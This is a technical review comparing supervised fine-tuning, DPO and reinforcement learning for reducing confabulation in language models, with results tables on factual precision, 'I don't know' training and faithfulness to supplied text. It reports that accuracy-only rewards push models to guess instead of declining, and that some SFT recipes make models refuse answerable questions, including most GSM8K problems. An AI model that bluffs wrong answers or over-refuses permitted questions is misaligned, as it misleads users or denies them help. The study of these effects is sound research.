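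Lin and colleagues also reported that the gains did not reduce helpfulness, with the full method winning 51.2% of comparisons against the standard recipe. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained all four combinations at 70 billion parameters and got a different result. Their version of the full method had a precision of 54.2% on biographies, above the published figure, but won only 37.7% of comparisons. They had to substitute open reward models for unreleased ones and use a different judge, so the original claim could still be true of the original models, but it would be unwise to rely on it.

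### Precision, false claims and length

Whether standard DPO helped on Alpaca Fact depends on the measure. It raised precision from 38.6% to 41.6%, but it also gave readers more errors to catch, as false claims rose from 29.0 to 34.6 per answer. Precision improved because correct claims rose proportionally faster, from 16.7 to 22.9. On biographies, standard DPO made both measures worse. It added 3.5 correct claims and 8.2 false ones per answer, and precision fell from 44.7% to 42.3%.

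Counting false claims also changes the result of the four-way comparison, because by this count the new SFT data did at least as well as the factuality pairs on every test set. With standard DPO, the SFT data left 28.7 false claims per biography, compared with 30.3 for the factuality pairs. The figures were 22.0 and 23.3 on FAVA and practically equal on Alpaca Fact. The SFT data had lower precision on Alpaca Fact and FAVA because it also produced fewer correct claims there than the factuality pairs.

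Lin and colleagues measured how the preference stage changed the length of answers, starting from standard SFT. The figures are averages, probably in characters.

| Training | Alpaca Eval (all prompts) | Biographies | Alpaca Fact | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 897 | 1,221 | 969 | 912 |
| SFT, then DPO on helpfulness pairs | 1,470 | 1,494 | 1,586 | 1,540 |
| SFT, then DPO on factuality pairs | 1,160 | 1,166 | 1,192 | 1,104 |
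| SFT, then DPO on both | 1,474 | 1,395 | 1,528 | 1,422 |

The helpfulness pairs made answers on Alpaca Fact 64% longer, as expected from a judge that favours detail. Shorter answers explain little of the drop in false claims from the factuality pairs. DPO on those pairs alone made answers on Alpaca Fact 23% longer than after SFT, yet false claims fell by about a third, from 29.0 to 19.0. Adding factuality pairs to the helpfulness pairs shortened answers on the three factual tests by 4% to 8% and cut false claims by 13% to 17%. Length did not change on the full range of Alpaca Eval prompts, so the shortening seems to be confined to questions of fact.

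When Lin and colleagues built factuality pairs from every prompt instead of only the fact-seeking ones, precision on biographies rose from 45.0% to 46.8%, but the win rate fell from 51.7% to 46.8%.

### Larger gains from preference pairs

Other experiments found much larger gains from preference training than *FLAME* did. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had Llama models write several answers to each prompt, scored each answer for accuracy and paired every two answers whose scores differed. One version of the score was the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. The other used no outside source. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, Llama 1 7B answered it 20 times, and the claim's score was the share of answers that agreed with the most common one. The table gives results for Llama 2 7B on 59 people and 50 medical conditions that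 were not in the training set.

| Training | Biographies: correct / false claims | Precision | Medical answers: correct / false claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.2 / 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 / 6.8 | 63.5% |
| DPO, pairs ranked by Wikipedia | 17.1 / 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 / 3.5 | 78.3% |
| DPO, pairs ranked by agreement | 11.3 / 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 / 4.8 | 70.4% |

Ranking by Wikipedia increased correct claims and reduced false ones. Ranking by agreement also cut false claims by more than half on biographies, with a small loss of correct ones. Much of the benefit is therefore available without teaching the model new facts, because the pairs only have to indicate which of its own statements are unreliable.

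Human raters confirmed the gain measured by the automatic fact-checker. They checked answers from Llama 1 7B and found that accuracy rose from 58.2% to 84.6% on biographies and from 66.2% to 83.8% on medical questions. However, GPT-4 rated the new answers less conversational than the SFT model's in most cases, and some biographies listed events out of order.

Tian and colleagues' comparison has a weak SFT baseline. They trained the SFT model on all the sampled answers, accurate or not, and used the accuracy scores only for DPO. The experiment shows that accuracy scores help a lot, but not that DPO makes better use of them than SFT would.

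Gu and colleagues refined the pairs further. An answer that is better overall may still contain false sentences, and ordinary DPO makes those more likely along with the rest. It also makes the true sentences in the rejected answer less likely. They therefore labelled each sentence and left the misleading ones out of the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\sum_{i\in T_w}\log\rho(s_i)-\beta\sum_{j\in F_l}\log\rho(s_j)\right)\right]$$

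$T_w$ is the set of true sentences in the chosen answer, $F_l$ is the set of false sentences in the rejected one, and $\rho(s)$ is the change in a sentence's probability relative to the reference model, given the text before it. On questions from the paper's own dataset, this method raised the share of correct sentences to 77.5%, compared with 68.4% for DPO on whole answers. The program that labelled the training data also graded that test. Under FActScore, which the method did not use in training, the scores are closer, at 25.6% and 23.4%.

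On biographies, which were not in the training data, precision rose from 30.3% to 39.4%. False claims fell by about half, from 31.6 to 15.2, but correct claims also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. The method of Tian and colleagues, applied to the same model, reached 38.0% precision and kept 15.9 correct claims, so the extra labelling helped little there.

The score on the in-domain test was also higher when the prompts covered more topics. It was 69.0% with one question on each of 2,682 topics and 65.0% with three questions on each of 894 topics, the same number of questions in total.

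### Correcting the pairs

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) started from an existing collection of preference pairs that nobody had checked for accuracy. Its method, F-DPO, labels each answer $h = 0$ if GPT-4o-mini classifies it as factual and $h = 1$ if not, then makes two changes.

The first is label flipping, which swaps the chosen and rejected answers when the chosen one is false and the rejected one is factual. Suppose a rater preferred a confident answer that Sydney is the capital of Australia to a plain one that names Canberra. Standard DPO would train the model towards the Sydney answer, but F-DPO flips the labels and trains it towards Canberra.

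The second is a factuality margin. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,(m-\lambda\,\Delta h)\bigr)\right],\qquad m=\log\frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)},\qquad \Delta h=h_l-h_w$$

where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the labels of the chosen and rejected answers. When both have the same label, $\Delta h$ is 0 and the loss is that of ordinary DPO. When only the chosen answer is factual, $\Delta h$ is 1, and the model has to widen the gap $m$ by an extra $\lambda$ to reach the same loss. With $\lambda=100$, the setting in the main experiments, such a pair keeps a strong influence long after standard DPO would have treated it as learned. *The Alignment Paradox* put a ceiling on this gap in order to limit confident errors, and F-DPO does the opposite, so it would be worth testing whether the errors that remain become more confident.

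The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini scored an answer below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

| Model | Standard DPO | Flipping only | Margin only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.0% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 29.0% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.2% | 6.4% | 8.8% | 6.8% |

This two-by-two experiment varies both the data and the loss within preference training, but it separates their effects less cleanly than it seems to. Without flipping, a misordered pair has $\Delta h=-1$, so the formula as written adds 100 to the gap and the pair has almost no effect on training. The margin therefore in effect filters out bad data, in addition to emphasizing good data.

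The improvements are smaller on data other than the original. On AlpacaEval, the rate for Qwen2.5 14B was 0.9% before training, 1.8% after standard DPO and 0.8% after F-DPO. For Qwen3 8B, F-DPO raised the rate from 1.7% to 3.0%.

Chaduvula and colleagues also compared F-DPO with supervised training on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The first column gives the share of questions on which Qwen2.5 14B ranked the true answer first among several options. The second scores how strongly the model favoured the true options when more than one was true, and the last measures how similar its written answers were to reference answers (ROUGE-L).

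| Training | True answer ranked first | Several true options | Similarity to reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (instruction-tuned model) | 50.0% | 35.7% | 0.315 |
| SFT | 37.1% | 28.6% | 0.363 |
| Factual SFT | 39.3% | 29.6% | 0.383 |
| Standard DPO | 47.2% | 36.2% | 0.318 |
| F-DPO | 58.5% | 53.1% | 0.306 |
| Factual SFT, then standard DPO | 45.2% | 34.0% | 0.344 |
| Factual SFT, then F-DPO | 56.1% | 51.5% | 0.318 |

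When models are tested on ranking ready-made answers, preference data and loss matter far more than the supervised stage. Replacing standard DPO with F-DPO adds about 11 points with or without factual SFT, while factual SFT lowers the score by about 2 points with either method. But this task is very close to what DPO trains a model to do, and performance on it is little evidence of how well a model writes long answers. The supervised stage matters more on the similarity of written text, though a similar answer need not be true. The published results also include a third multiple-choice measure that is identical to the first in every row, probably because of a reporting mistake.

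Factual SFT was a weak baseline here. Chaduvula and colleagues describe it only as training on factually correct demonstrations, and they do not report checking whether Qwen already knew the facts in them. Training on unfamiliar facts can do harm even when the facts are true. Factual SFT left the model 11 points worse at ranking than no training, which suggests a poor training recipe more than a limit on what supervised data can do.

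### Giving SFT the same fact-checker

A fairer comparison would use SFT on the model's own most accurate answers, chosen by the fact-checker that ranks the preference pairs. Gu and colleagues showed that such answers are easy to obtain. When they sampled 16 answers to each question from the untrained model and kept the best, 73.4% of sentences were correct, compared with 70.7% for a single sampled answer from the trained model. The same program picked and graded the 16 answers, which inflates the first figure. They did not try SFT on the selected answers.

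Huang and Chen (2024) ran a similar test in *FACTALIGN*. They trained Gemma 2B with KTO, a preference method that doesn't need paired answers, and added a similar loss for single sentences. For comparison, they ran further SFT on selected answers from the same data. Their main measure, F1@100, combines precision with a score for detail that reaches its maximum at 100 claims.

| Training of Gemma 2B after initial SFT | Precision | F1@100 |
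|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 61.7% |
| SFT on selected answers | 77.9% | 68.3% |
| One round of preference training | 78.4% | 77.1% |
| One round, without general preference data | 65.7% | 61.3% |
| Three rounds, with new answers each time | 79.6% | 86.5% |

SFT on selected answers came within 0.6 points of one round of preference training in precision. The gap in F1@100 is much larger because preference training made the answers longer. This was expected because an answer counted as good only if its F1@100 was above 75%. After three rounds, claims per answer doubled from 66.8 to 135.1. At the reported precision, false claims per answer rose from roughly 15 to 28, though the test prompts asked for as much detail as possible.

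For the fourth row, Huang and Chen removed the general preference data and kept only the factuality data. The model began to repeat itself, and precision fell by almost 12 points from its starting level. Amatya and colleagues had the same problem when they retrained the method for three rounds without the general data. F1@100 fell by 2.6 points instead of rising by 24.8.

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen and colleagues used a stronger supervised stage, running SFT on the most precise of the model's own answers. On average, the DPO stage that followed added about as much precision as SFT, but the balance again depended on the test. On LongFact, where prompts call for several paragraphs about a given subject, SFT added 15.1 points and DPO added 4.6. On the hard part of Factory, a set of prompts chosen to be difficult for strong models, SFT added 4.4 points and DPO added 24.3.

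The large gain on Factory somewhat overstates the improvement. The number of supported claims more than doubled, from 7.1 to 16.4, but the win rate against the original model fell from 54.9% to 30.1%. Some of the extra claims were probably true but irrelevant. The two stages are also hard to compare directly, because SFT taught the model to reason before answering as well as to be accurate, and DPO added about 3,700 pairs on new prompts. A second round of SFT on the best answers to those prompts would have shown how much of DPO's contribution came from the rejected answers and how much from the additional data.

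### The same methods on a common test

Each of these studies used its own base model, data and fact-checker. Amatya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with each of five factuality methods, including FLAME, FACTALIGN and Chen and colleagues' GRPO method, and scored the results with the same tools.

On biographies, precision was 35.1% for the untrained model, 33.8% for FLAME, 34.3% for FACTALIGN and 34.2% for the GRPO method. None of these differences is statistically significant. FAITH had the highest precision, 37.4%, with one-sentence answers that contained 0.4 supported claims on average. On Alpaca Fact, FLAME and the GRPO method were within one percentage point of the untrained model's 61.8%.

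Amatya and colleagues also scored each method after its supervised stage and again after preference training or reinforcement learning. The later stage changed precision on long answers by less than three points in every case, and none of the changes was significant. They think the later stage has little left to change because the supervised stage has already set the format and length of the answers.

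This doesn't refute the original results. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had already been through its developer's preference training, whereas *FLAME* started from a pretrained model that had plenty of room to improve. Amatya and colleagues also updated only small add-on weights, trained each method once and used less training than the original studies. Their attempt to repeat Chen and colleagues' experiment used a tenth of the published training and raised precision on biographies by only about one point. Still, a developer who applies one of these recipes to an already tuned model on a modest budget should expect gains much closer to those Amatya and colleagues found than to those in the original studies.

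Scores vary more with the fact-checking procedure than with the training method. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the methods changed. Two of them also labelled 300 claims by hand. Where their labels agreed, the automatic checker was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so many of the claims counted as false in such tests are true statements for which the checker found no support. A lead of one or two points on a test like this, like those between the two changes in *FLAME*, is too small to show which method does more.

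## Which is better at teaching a model to say it does not know?

A model can also confabulate less without learning anything new, by declining questions it would get wrong. SFT and preference training can both teach this. In experiments that compare them, SFT usually makes a model decline many questions it could have answered, while DPO preserves more correct answers but declines fewer of the questions it should. The results give a rough estimate of how harmful a wrong answer must be, relative to the value of a correct one, before SFT becomes the better choice. Reinforcement learning lets a developer set the penalty for wrong answers directly in the reward, and it outperformed both SFT and DPO in a 2026 comparison.

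### How developers build the data

Models know different things, so each one needs its own set of "I don't know" examples. To build the set, developers have the model answer each question $n$ times and count the correct answers, $k$. They then choose a threshold $\tau$ and label the question:

$$\text{label}=\begin{cases}\text{known} & \text{if } k/n\ge\tau\\ \text{unknown} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

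In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) used SFT and DPO to teach Llama 2 7B Chat, now an old model, to say when it does not know. They sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question and counted the question as known only if all ten were correct ($\tau = 1$). For SFT, the target for a known question was one of the model's own correct answers, and the target for an unknown question was a fixed sentence saying that the question was beyond the model's knowledge. For DPO, the training pairs favored a correct answer over a refusal when the question was known, and a refusal over a wrong answer when it was unknown.

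The labels have to come from the model being trained. When Cheng and colleagues ran SFT on labels made for another model, Mistral 7B, the truthful rate (correct answers plus refusals of questions the model could not answer) fell from 74.8% to 69.0%. With labels made for Baichuan2 7B, it fell to 61.9%, and the model wrongly declined to answer 36% of all questions.

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) introduced an early supervised method in *R-Tuning*. They asked the model each training question once and compared its reply with the reference answer. They then trained it on the reference answer, followed by "I am sure" if its reply had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. In a variant that generally worked better, they sampled ten answers to each question and marked the half of the questions with the most varied answers as unsure. This format still trains the model on facts it doesn't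 know, which can itself cause confabulation.

Zhang and colleagues got mixed results when they measured how well a model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, on a scale where 100 is perfect. On MMLU subjects that were in the training data, LLaMA-13B scored 68.9 with their method and 51.9 after ordinary SFT. On types of factual question that were not in the training data, LLaMA-7B scored 74.6 with their method and 78.1 after ordinary SFT. They did not test preference training.

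### SFT and DPO on trivia questions

The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B Chat. Cheng and colleagues trained only on TriviaQA, so Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, tests whether the behaviour carries over. The last row shows what a model would score by declining every question.

| Method | TriviaQA: correct | Right refusals | Truthful rate | Natural Questions: correct | Right refusals | Truthful rate |
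|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt only | 37.4% | 29.6% | 66.9% | 19.8% | 41.7% | 61.5% |
| SFT | 28.6% | 46.2% | 74.8% | 15.9% | 54.0% | 69.9% |
| SFT on data from many thresholds | 27.4% | 48.6% | 75.9% | 15.4% | 56.9% | 72.3% |
| DPO | 39.3% | 38.6% | 77.9% | 20.9% | 45.6% | 66.5% |
| Best of ten answers, picked by a reward model | 38.4% | 40.6% | 79.0% | 20.6% | 47.4% | 68.0% |
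| Declining every question | 0% | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 75.4% | 75.4% |

DPO has the higher truthful rate on TriviaQA, and SFT has the higher one on Natural Questions. On both datasets, SFT declines more and DPO answers more. Natural Questions contains more questions whose answers the model doesn't know, so declining is more often the right response there. A model that declined every question would have had a higher truthful rate there than any of the trained models, so SFT's lead on Natural Questions is weak evidence that it better recognises what it knows.

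Cheng and colleagues found that a higher threshold gave fewer correct answers, more correct refusals and a higher truthful rate. But part of the improvement may come from the scoring, because raising the threshold also labels more test questions as unknown, which makes a refusal more likely to count as correct.

The DPO model also depended heavily on SFT. It started from a model that had been through SFT on half the data, and its loss included a small SFT term with a weight of 0.01. Without that term, the truthful rate on TriviaQA was 66.1% instead of 77.9%, a much bigger difference than the 3 points between DPO and SFT. Some of this is a measurement problem, because a refusal counted only if it used the expected wording, which DPO without the SFT term sometimes failed to reproduce. At a threshold of 0.5, DPO reproduced the wording without the SFT term, and adding the term lowered the truthful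 rate from 74.3% to 72.4%.

One likely reason that DPO brings back answers is that all the refusals are the same sentence. Training on each pair for a known question makes that sentence less likely, and some of the effect probably spreads to unknown questions. DPO also tends to make models more confident, which would make them refuse less.

Models are much better at declining questions about things that don't exist. On questions about invented entities, the prompt instruction alone produced refusals 92% of the time, and SFT and DPO each reached 98%. The two methods differ mainly on questions that the model can sometimes answer.

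### What a wrong answer costs

The truthful rate gives a right refusal the same credit as a correct answer, which few users would. Suppose instead that a correct answer is worth 1, any refusal is worth 0 and a wrong answer costs $c$. A model that gives a share $C$ of correct answers and $W$ of wrong ones is then worth

$$U=C-cW$$

and SFT overtakes DPO when $c$ exceeds

$$c^*=\frac{C_{\text{DPO}}-C_{\text{SFT}}}{W_{\text{DPO}}-W_{\text{SFT}}}$$

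On TriviaQA, the SFT model gave 28.6% correct answers and 6.0% wrong ones. It also wrongly declined about 43% of the questions it knew, or 19.2% of all questions. For DPO, Cheng and colleagues did not separate wrong answers from wrong refusals, which together make up 22.1% of questions. Even if all of these were wrong answers, $c^*$ would be 10.7 divided by 16.1, or about 0.67. DPO is therefore better whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is less than two-thirds of the credit for a correct one.

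The true break-even point is probably higher, because some of the 22.1% must be wrong refusals. If both models get every known question right when they attempt it, the SFT model must have been right on about 32% of the unknown questions it attempted. This is plausible, since a question counted as unknown even if the model got it right nine times out of ten. If the DPO model had the same success rate on the unknown questions it attempted, it gave about 11% wrong answers, and $c^*$ is about 2. By this rough estimate, SFT is better where one error outweighs two correct answers, and DPO is better where errors matter less, as in a trivia game.

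The same approach gives a lower break-even on Natural Questions, between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on how often the models were right on unknown questions. This estimate is less certain because neither model's error rate is available.

### The same test with images

The image experiment by Song and colleagues followed the same design, with a threshold of 0.7, and included two other preference methods besides DPO. CPO works without a reference model. ORPO adds a preference term to the SFT loss:

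$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right)\right],\qquad \text{odds}(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{1-\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the weight of the preference term, which falls as the chosen answer's odds rise relative to the rejected one's.

Each cell below gives the truthful rate, followed by correct answers as a share of all questions. In the columns marked "guided", the prompt included an instruction to say "I don't know" when the model didn't know, along with one example answer and one example refusal.

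| Training | LLaVA-1.5 7B | 7B, guided | LLaVA-1.5 13B | 13B, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% / 45.8% | 57.9% / 45.5% | 54.2% / 49.9% | 69.4% / 49.6% |
| SFT | 67.1% / 34.4% | 64.4% / 27.6% | 73.5% / 34.4% | 67.3% / 27.5% |
| DPO | 57.4% / 51.9% | 63.1% / 45.3% | 56.9% / 50.2% | 71.1% / 49.7% |
| CPO | 58.3% / 44.4% | 67.3% / 42.8% | 63.9% / 44.9% | 74.0% / 43.7% |
| ORPO | 60.0% / 45.9% | 66.5% / 40.0% | 66.2% / 45.8% | 76.6% / 42.7% |

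Without guidance, SFT has the highest truthful rate for both models, 7 points above the best preference method. With guidance, CPO leads for the smaller model and ORPO for the larger one, while SFT leaves the larger model slightly worse than with no training. The guidance already encourages refusals, so it adds to SFT's tendency to produce too many and offsets the preference methods' tendency to produce too few. Developers who control the prompt therefore have less need for the extra refusals that SFT produces.

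The paper describes the preference methods as a second stage after SFT. If so, DPO undid most of what SFT had taught the 7B model. Correct refusals without guidance were 1.8% before training, 32.7% after SFT and 5.5% after DPO. In this dataset, 60% of the questions were known, so most pairs trained the model to answer rather than refuse.

Song and colleagues don't report wrong answers separately either, so their results can only bound the break-even point between SFT and DPO. For the 7B model without guidance, it is at least 0.41. It is probably below 1, because the DPO model declined only 14% of the unknown questions while the SFT model declined 82%, which suggests that the DPO model made many more errors.

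The refusals carried over to other kinds of question, though not equally well. On science questions with guidance, the truthful rate rose from 56.1% to 59.5% with SFT, 60.1% with DPO and 63.8% with ORPO. The SFT model declined 95.6% of questions about blurred or obscured photographs, while the DPO model declined 82.8%, slightly fewer than the untrained model. However, that test contained only questions that the model should decline, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

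### Why guessing pays

The reward or score can itself teach a model to guess. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, cite an argument from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by Kalai and colleagues (2025) that scoring by accuracy alone always makes guessing look better than declining. Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of being right. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, guessing earns $p$ on average and declining earns nothing, so even a very unlikely guess is worth making. If a wrong answer costs $c$, guessing earns $p-c(1-p)$, which is positive only when

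$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

A model should then answer only when its chance of being right is above 50% for $c = 1$, or above 75% for $c = 3$. The threshold $\tau$ in "I don't know" data serves much the same purpose, but the developer applies it before training, based on what the model knew at the time.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four models on competition mathematics by reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. They then gave the models problems with no answer, for example because a necessary number was missing. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct declined to answer 30% of the problems in one such set before training and 8% afterwards, even though the prompt told it to say "I don't know" when it didn't know.

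They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions written by OpenAI's o3-mini, and rewarded the model for declining to answer those. The table compares the results with and without the replacement.

| Model | Unanswerable maths declined | Unanswerable factual questions declined | Accuracy on school maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
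| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

A small change to the data restored refusals in three of the four models. Accuracy fell by up to 5 points on GSM8K and by 3 to 10 points on a set of 40 harder competition problems. The smallest model learned to decline only when 30% of the problems in the mixture were unanswerable. Faulty data may explain some of the lost accuracy, because the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's rewritten problems and found that about 13% were not properly unanswerable.

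The transfer to factual questions is less impressive than it looks. All the answerable test questions were mathematical, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models also began to decline factual questions they could answer. Noticing that a problem lacks information is also a different skill from knowing the limits of one's own knowledge. Declining an answerable problem scored 0, the same as a wrong answer, so the models still had an incentive to guess when a problem was too hard for them.

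### A reward with three values

Wei and colleagues changed the reward instead. In their method, TruthRL, a correct answer scores 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. They trained with GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a group contains one refusal and one wrong answer, a reward that treats both as failures gives the model nothing to learn from. With three values, the refusal scores above the average and the wrong answer below it. In general, GRPO reinforces a refusal when wrong answers in the group outnumber right ones, and discourages it when right answers outnumber wrong ones. The questions the model is trained to refuse therefore change as it learns, whereas "I don't know" data fix them in advance.

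The table shows averages over four sets of factual questions for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with retrieved documents in the prompt. The score is correct answers minus wrong ones, which is $U$ above with $c=1$.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | −16.4 |
| SFT on reference answers | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0% | −17.8 |
| SFT with "I don't know" for unknown questions | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% | −8.7 |
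| DPO | 41.0% | 51.1% | 7.9% | −10.1 |
| DPO repeated with new pairs, best round | 44.3% | 31.7% | 24.0% | 12.6 |
| GRPO, right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 4.5 |
| GRPO, three-valued reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 25.6 |

GRPO with the three-valued reward gave at least as many correct answers as any SFT or DPO model and far fewer wrong ones, so it scores better than all of them whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. The right-or-wrong reward is better than the three-valued one only if that penalty is less than about 0.27. The right-or-wrong reward also eliminated almost all refusals, much as in the mathematics experiment.

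Fresh data explains part of the advantage over DPO. Wrong answers fell from 51.1% to 31.7% after three rounds of DPO with new pairs each time, but rose to 42.8% after a fourth.

The comparison is also unfair to SFT and DPO. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and labelled the question unknown only if none was correct, so SFT taught the model to answer even questions it had got right only once. The three-valued reward favours an answer only when it is more likely right than wrong. The experiment doesn't include labels with a threshold of one half, which would have given SFT and DPO the same goal as this reward. The single-round SFT and DPO models were only 1.4 points apart, so the choice between the two losses made little difference under these lenient labels.

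Without retrieved documents, SFT with the same kind of labels could make a model very cautious. After SFT, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct answered 9.8% of questions correctly and 11.3% wrongly, compared with 18.6% and 12.9% after TruthRL. SFT would score higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer were more than about 5.5 times the credit for a correct one. With a penalty that large, declining every question would score higher than using either model.

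SFT also made the model refuse math problems it could previously solve. Without further training, the Llama model solved 83.0% of the problems in GSM8K. After SFT with "I don't know" labels, it declined 91.3% of them and solved 2.4%, while the TruthRL model solved 84.6%. The labels may not be the only cause, since SFT on reference answers alone reduced accuracy to 16.3%. Perhaps training on short answers led the model to skip its working, without which it really couldn't solve the problems. A developer who tested only factual questions would have missed this drop in accuracy.

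The value of a refusal works as a dial. On CRAG, the question set used for training, Wei and colleagues tried three settings:

| Reward for declining | Answer when the chance of being right exceeds | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that 0 is the best setting, but this is unsurprising because their score also gives a refusal 0. A medical service might reasonably prefer the last row. SFT and DPO offer a similar choice through the threshold, but changing the threshold means relabelling the data.

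TruthRL also narrowed the gap between an open model and OpenAI's GPT-5, a strong model from 2025. Averaged over the four question sets, Llama 3.3 70B gave 50.9% correct and 21.0% wrong answers after TruthRL, while GPT-5 gave 65.1% and 28.3%. The Llama model is the better choice only if a wrong answer does at least about twice as much harm as a correct one does good. Its share of correct answers was already 50.7% before training, so almost all the improvement came from declining questions it would have got wrong.

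The method depends heavily on how answers are checked during training. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that judged answers with a simple rule-based check, the 8-billion-parameter model declined to answer about 96% of the CRAG questions and got essentially none right, probably because the rules rejected correct answers in unexpected wording. If the checker marks most answers wrong, declining becomes the best policy even when the model could answer correctly.

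## Which does more to keep answers tied to a supplied text?

A model can depart from a supplied document in two ways. It can add claims that the document doesn't support, or it can answer from memory when the document contradicts what it remembers. In the best-known comparison on the first error, supervised fine-tuning did better than preference training. On the second, preference training with purpose-built pairs has the larger gains, though its lead is wide only on questions like those in its training data.

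### Invented additions

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 with SFT on answers written by people, then with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to produce InstructGPT. Hired labellers then read answers to customers' prompts. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, such as summaries, they marked answers that contained made-up information. OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, gives the rates, combined across three model sizes.

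| Model | Answers with invented information | TruthfulQA score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41.4% | 22.4% |
| After SFT | 7.8% | 20.6% |
| After SFT and RLHF (InstructGPT) | 17.2% | 41.3% |

When the model answered from a supplied text, RLHF undid more than a quarter of the reduction in confabulation that SFT had achieved. This estimate uses a confabulation rate of 17.2% for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues put the rate at 21%, which would make the loss larger. On TruthfulQA, where the model answers from memory, RLHF nearly doubled the score, while SFT did not improve it.

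The two models were built on the same base models and tested on prompts from the same source, but InstructGPT was trained on more data because it is the SFT model with further training. SFT used about 13,000 prompts, the reward model another 33,000 with ranked answers, and the reinforcement learning 31,000. The figures therefore show the effect of RLHF after SFT, but not how RLHF would have performed without it.

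The preferences may explain the setback. Labellers put helpfulness first when they ranked answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the final models. Summaries, questions about a given text and extraction tasks made up only 8.7% of the prompts with ranked answers. Answer length may also have contributed, since the labellers marked whole answers. So this is evidence against using general preferences to protect grounding, but not much evidence about preference pairs built for that purpose. SFT does not always help either, since training on instruction data without passages made Wu and colleagues' model less faithful.

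### Pairs built for conflict

Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, built such pairs for the second error. They took facts about well-known subjects from Wikidata, a public database, and had GPT-4 write a passage around each one. They then replaced the key name in each passage with another of the same kind, so that one passage makes the English footballer Bobby Moore an American. The chosen answer reasons from the altered passage and the rejected answer from the real fact. The dataset, ConFiQA, also has questions that combine as many as four facts.

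The table shows how often each model's answer followed the altered passage on the single-fact questions. The reworded prompt attributes the passage to a speaker and asks for the answer in that speaker's opinion.

| Model | No training | Reworded prompt | SFT on the chosen answers | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 61.5% | 77.3% | 63.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 35.8% | 32.7% | 36.9% | 69.7% |
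| Mistral 7B Instruct | 39.3% | 60.3% | 39.4% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 24.0% | 58.0% | 24.8% | 74.3% |

DPO's gains also carried over to Natural Questions with altered passages, where the four trained models gave the passage's answer 89% to 98% of the time, compared with 51% to 61% before training.

Bi and colleagues conclude that SFT fails to generalise the aim of following the text, but their SFT run seems to have barely changed the model. It gained only 0.1 to 1.7 points, even though the SFT loss directly raises the probability of the faithful answers and the test questions are of the same kind as the training ones. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that SFT can't work, although it is good evidence that DPO works here.

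### Nine recipes from one model

In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) ran a broader comparison that gives SFT a better chance. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in nine ways, always from the same starting point, and tested each version on CounterFact, a set of short factual statements.

The test has two passes. In the first, the starting model completes a statement with no text supplied, and the researchers keep the 1,089 items it gets right. In the second, a false version comes first, as in "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Eiffel Tower is in". The model can now follow the text or its memory, and the main measure is

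$$\text{update rate}=\frac{n_{\text{text}}}{n_{\text{text}}+n_{\text{memory}}}$$

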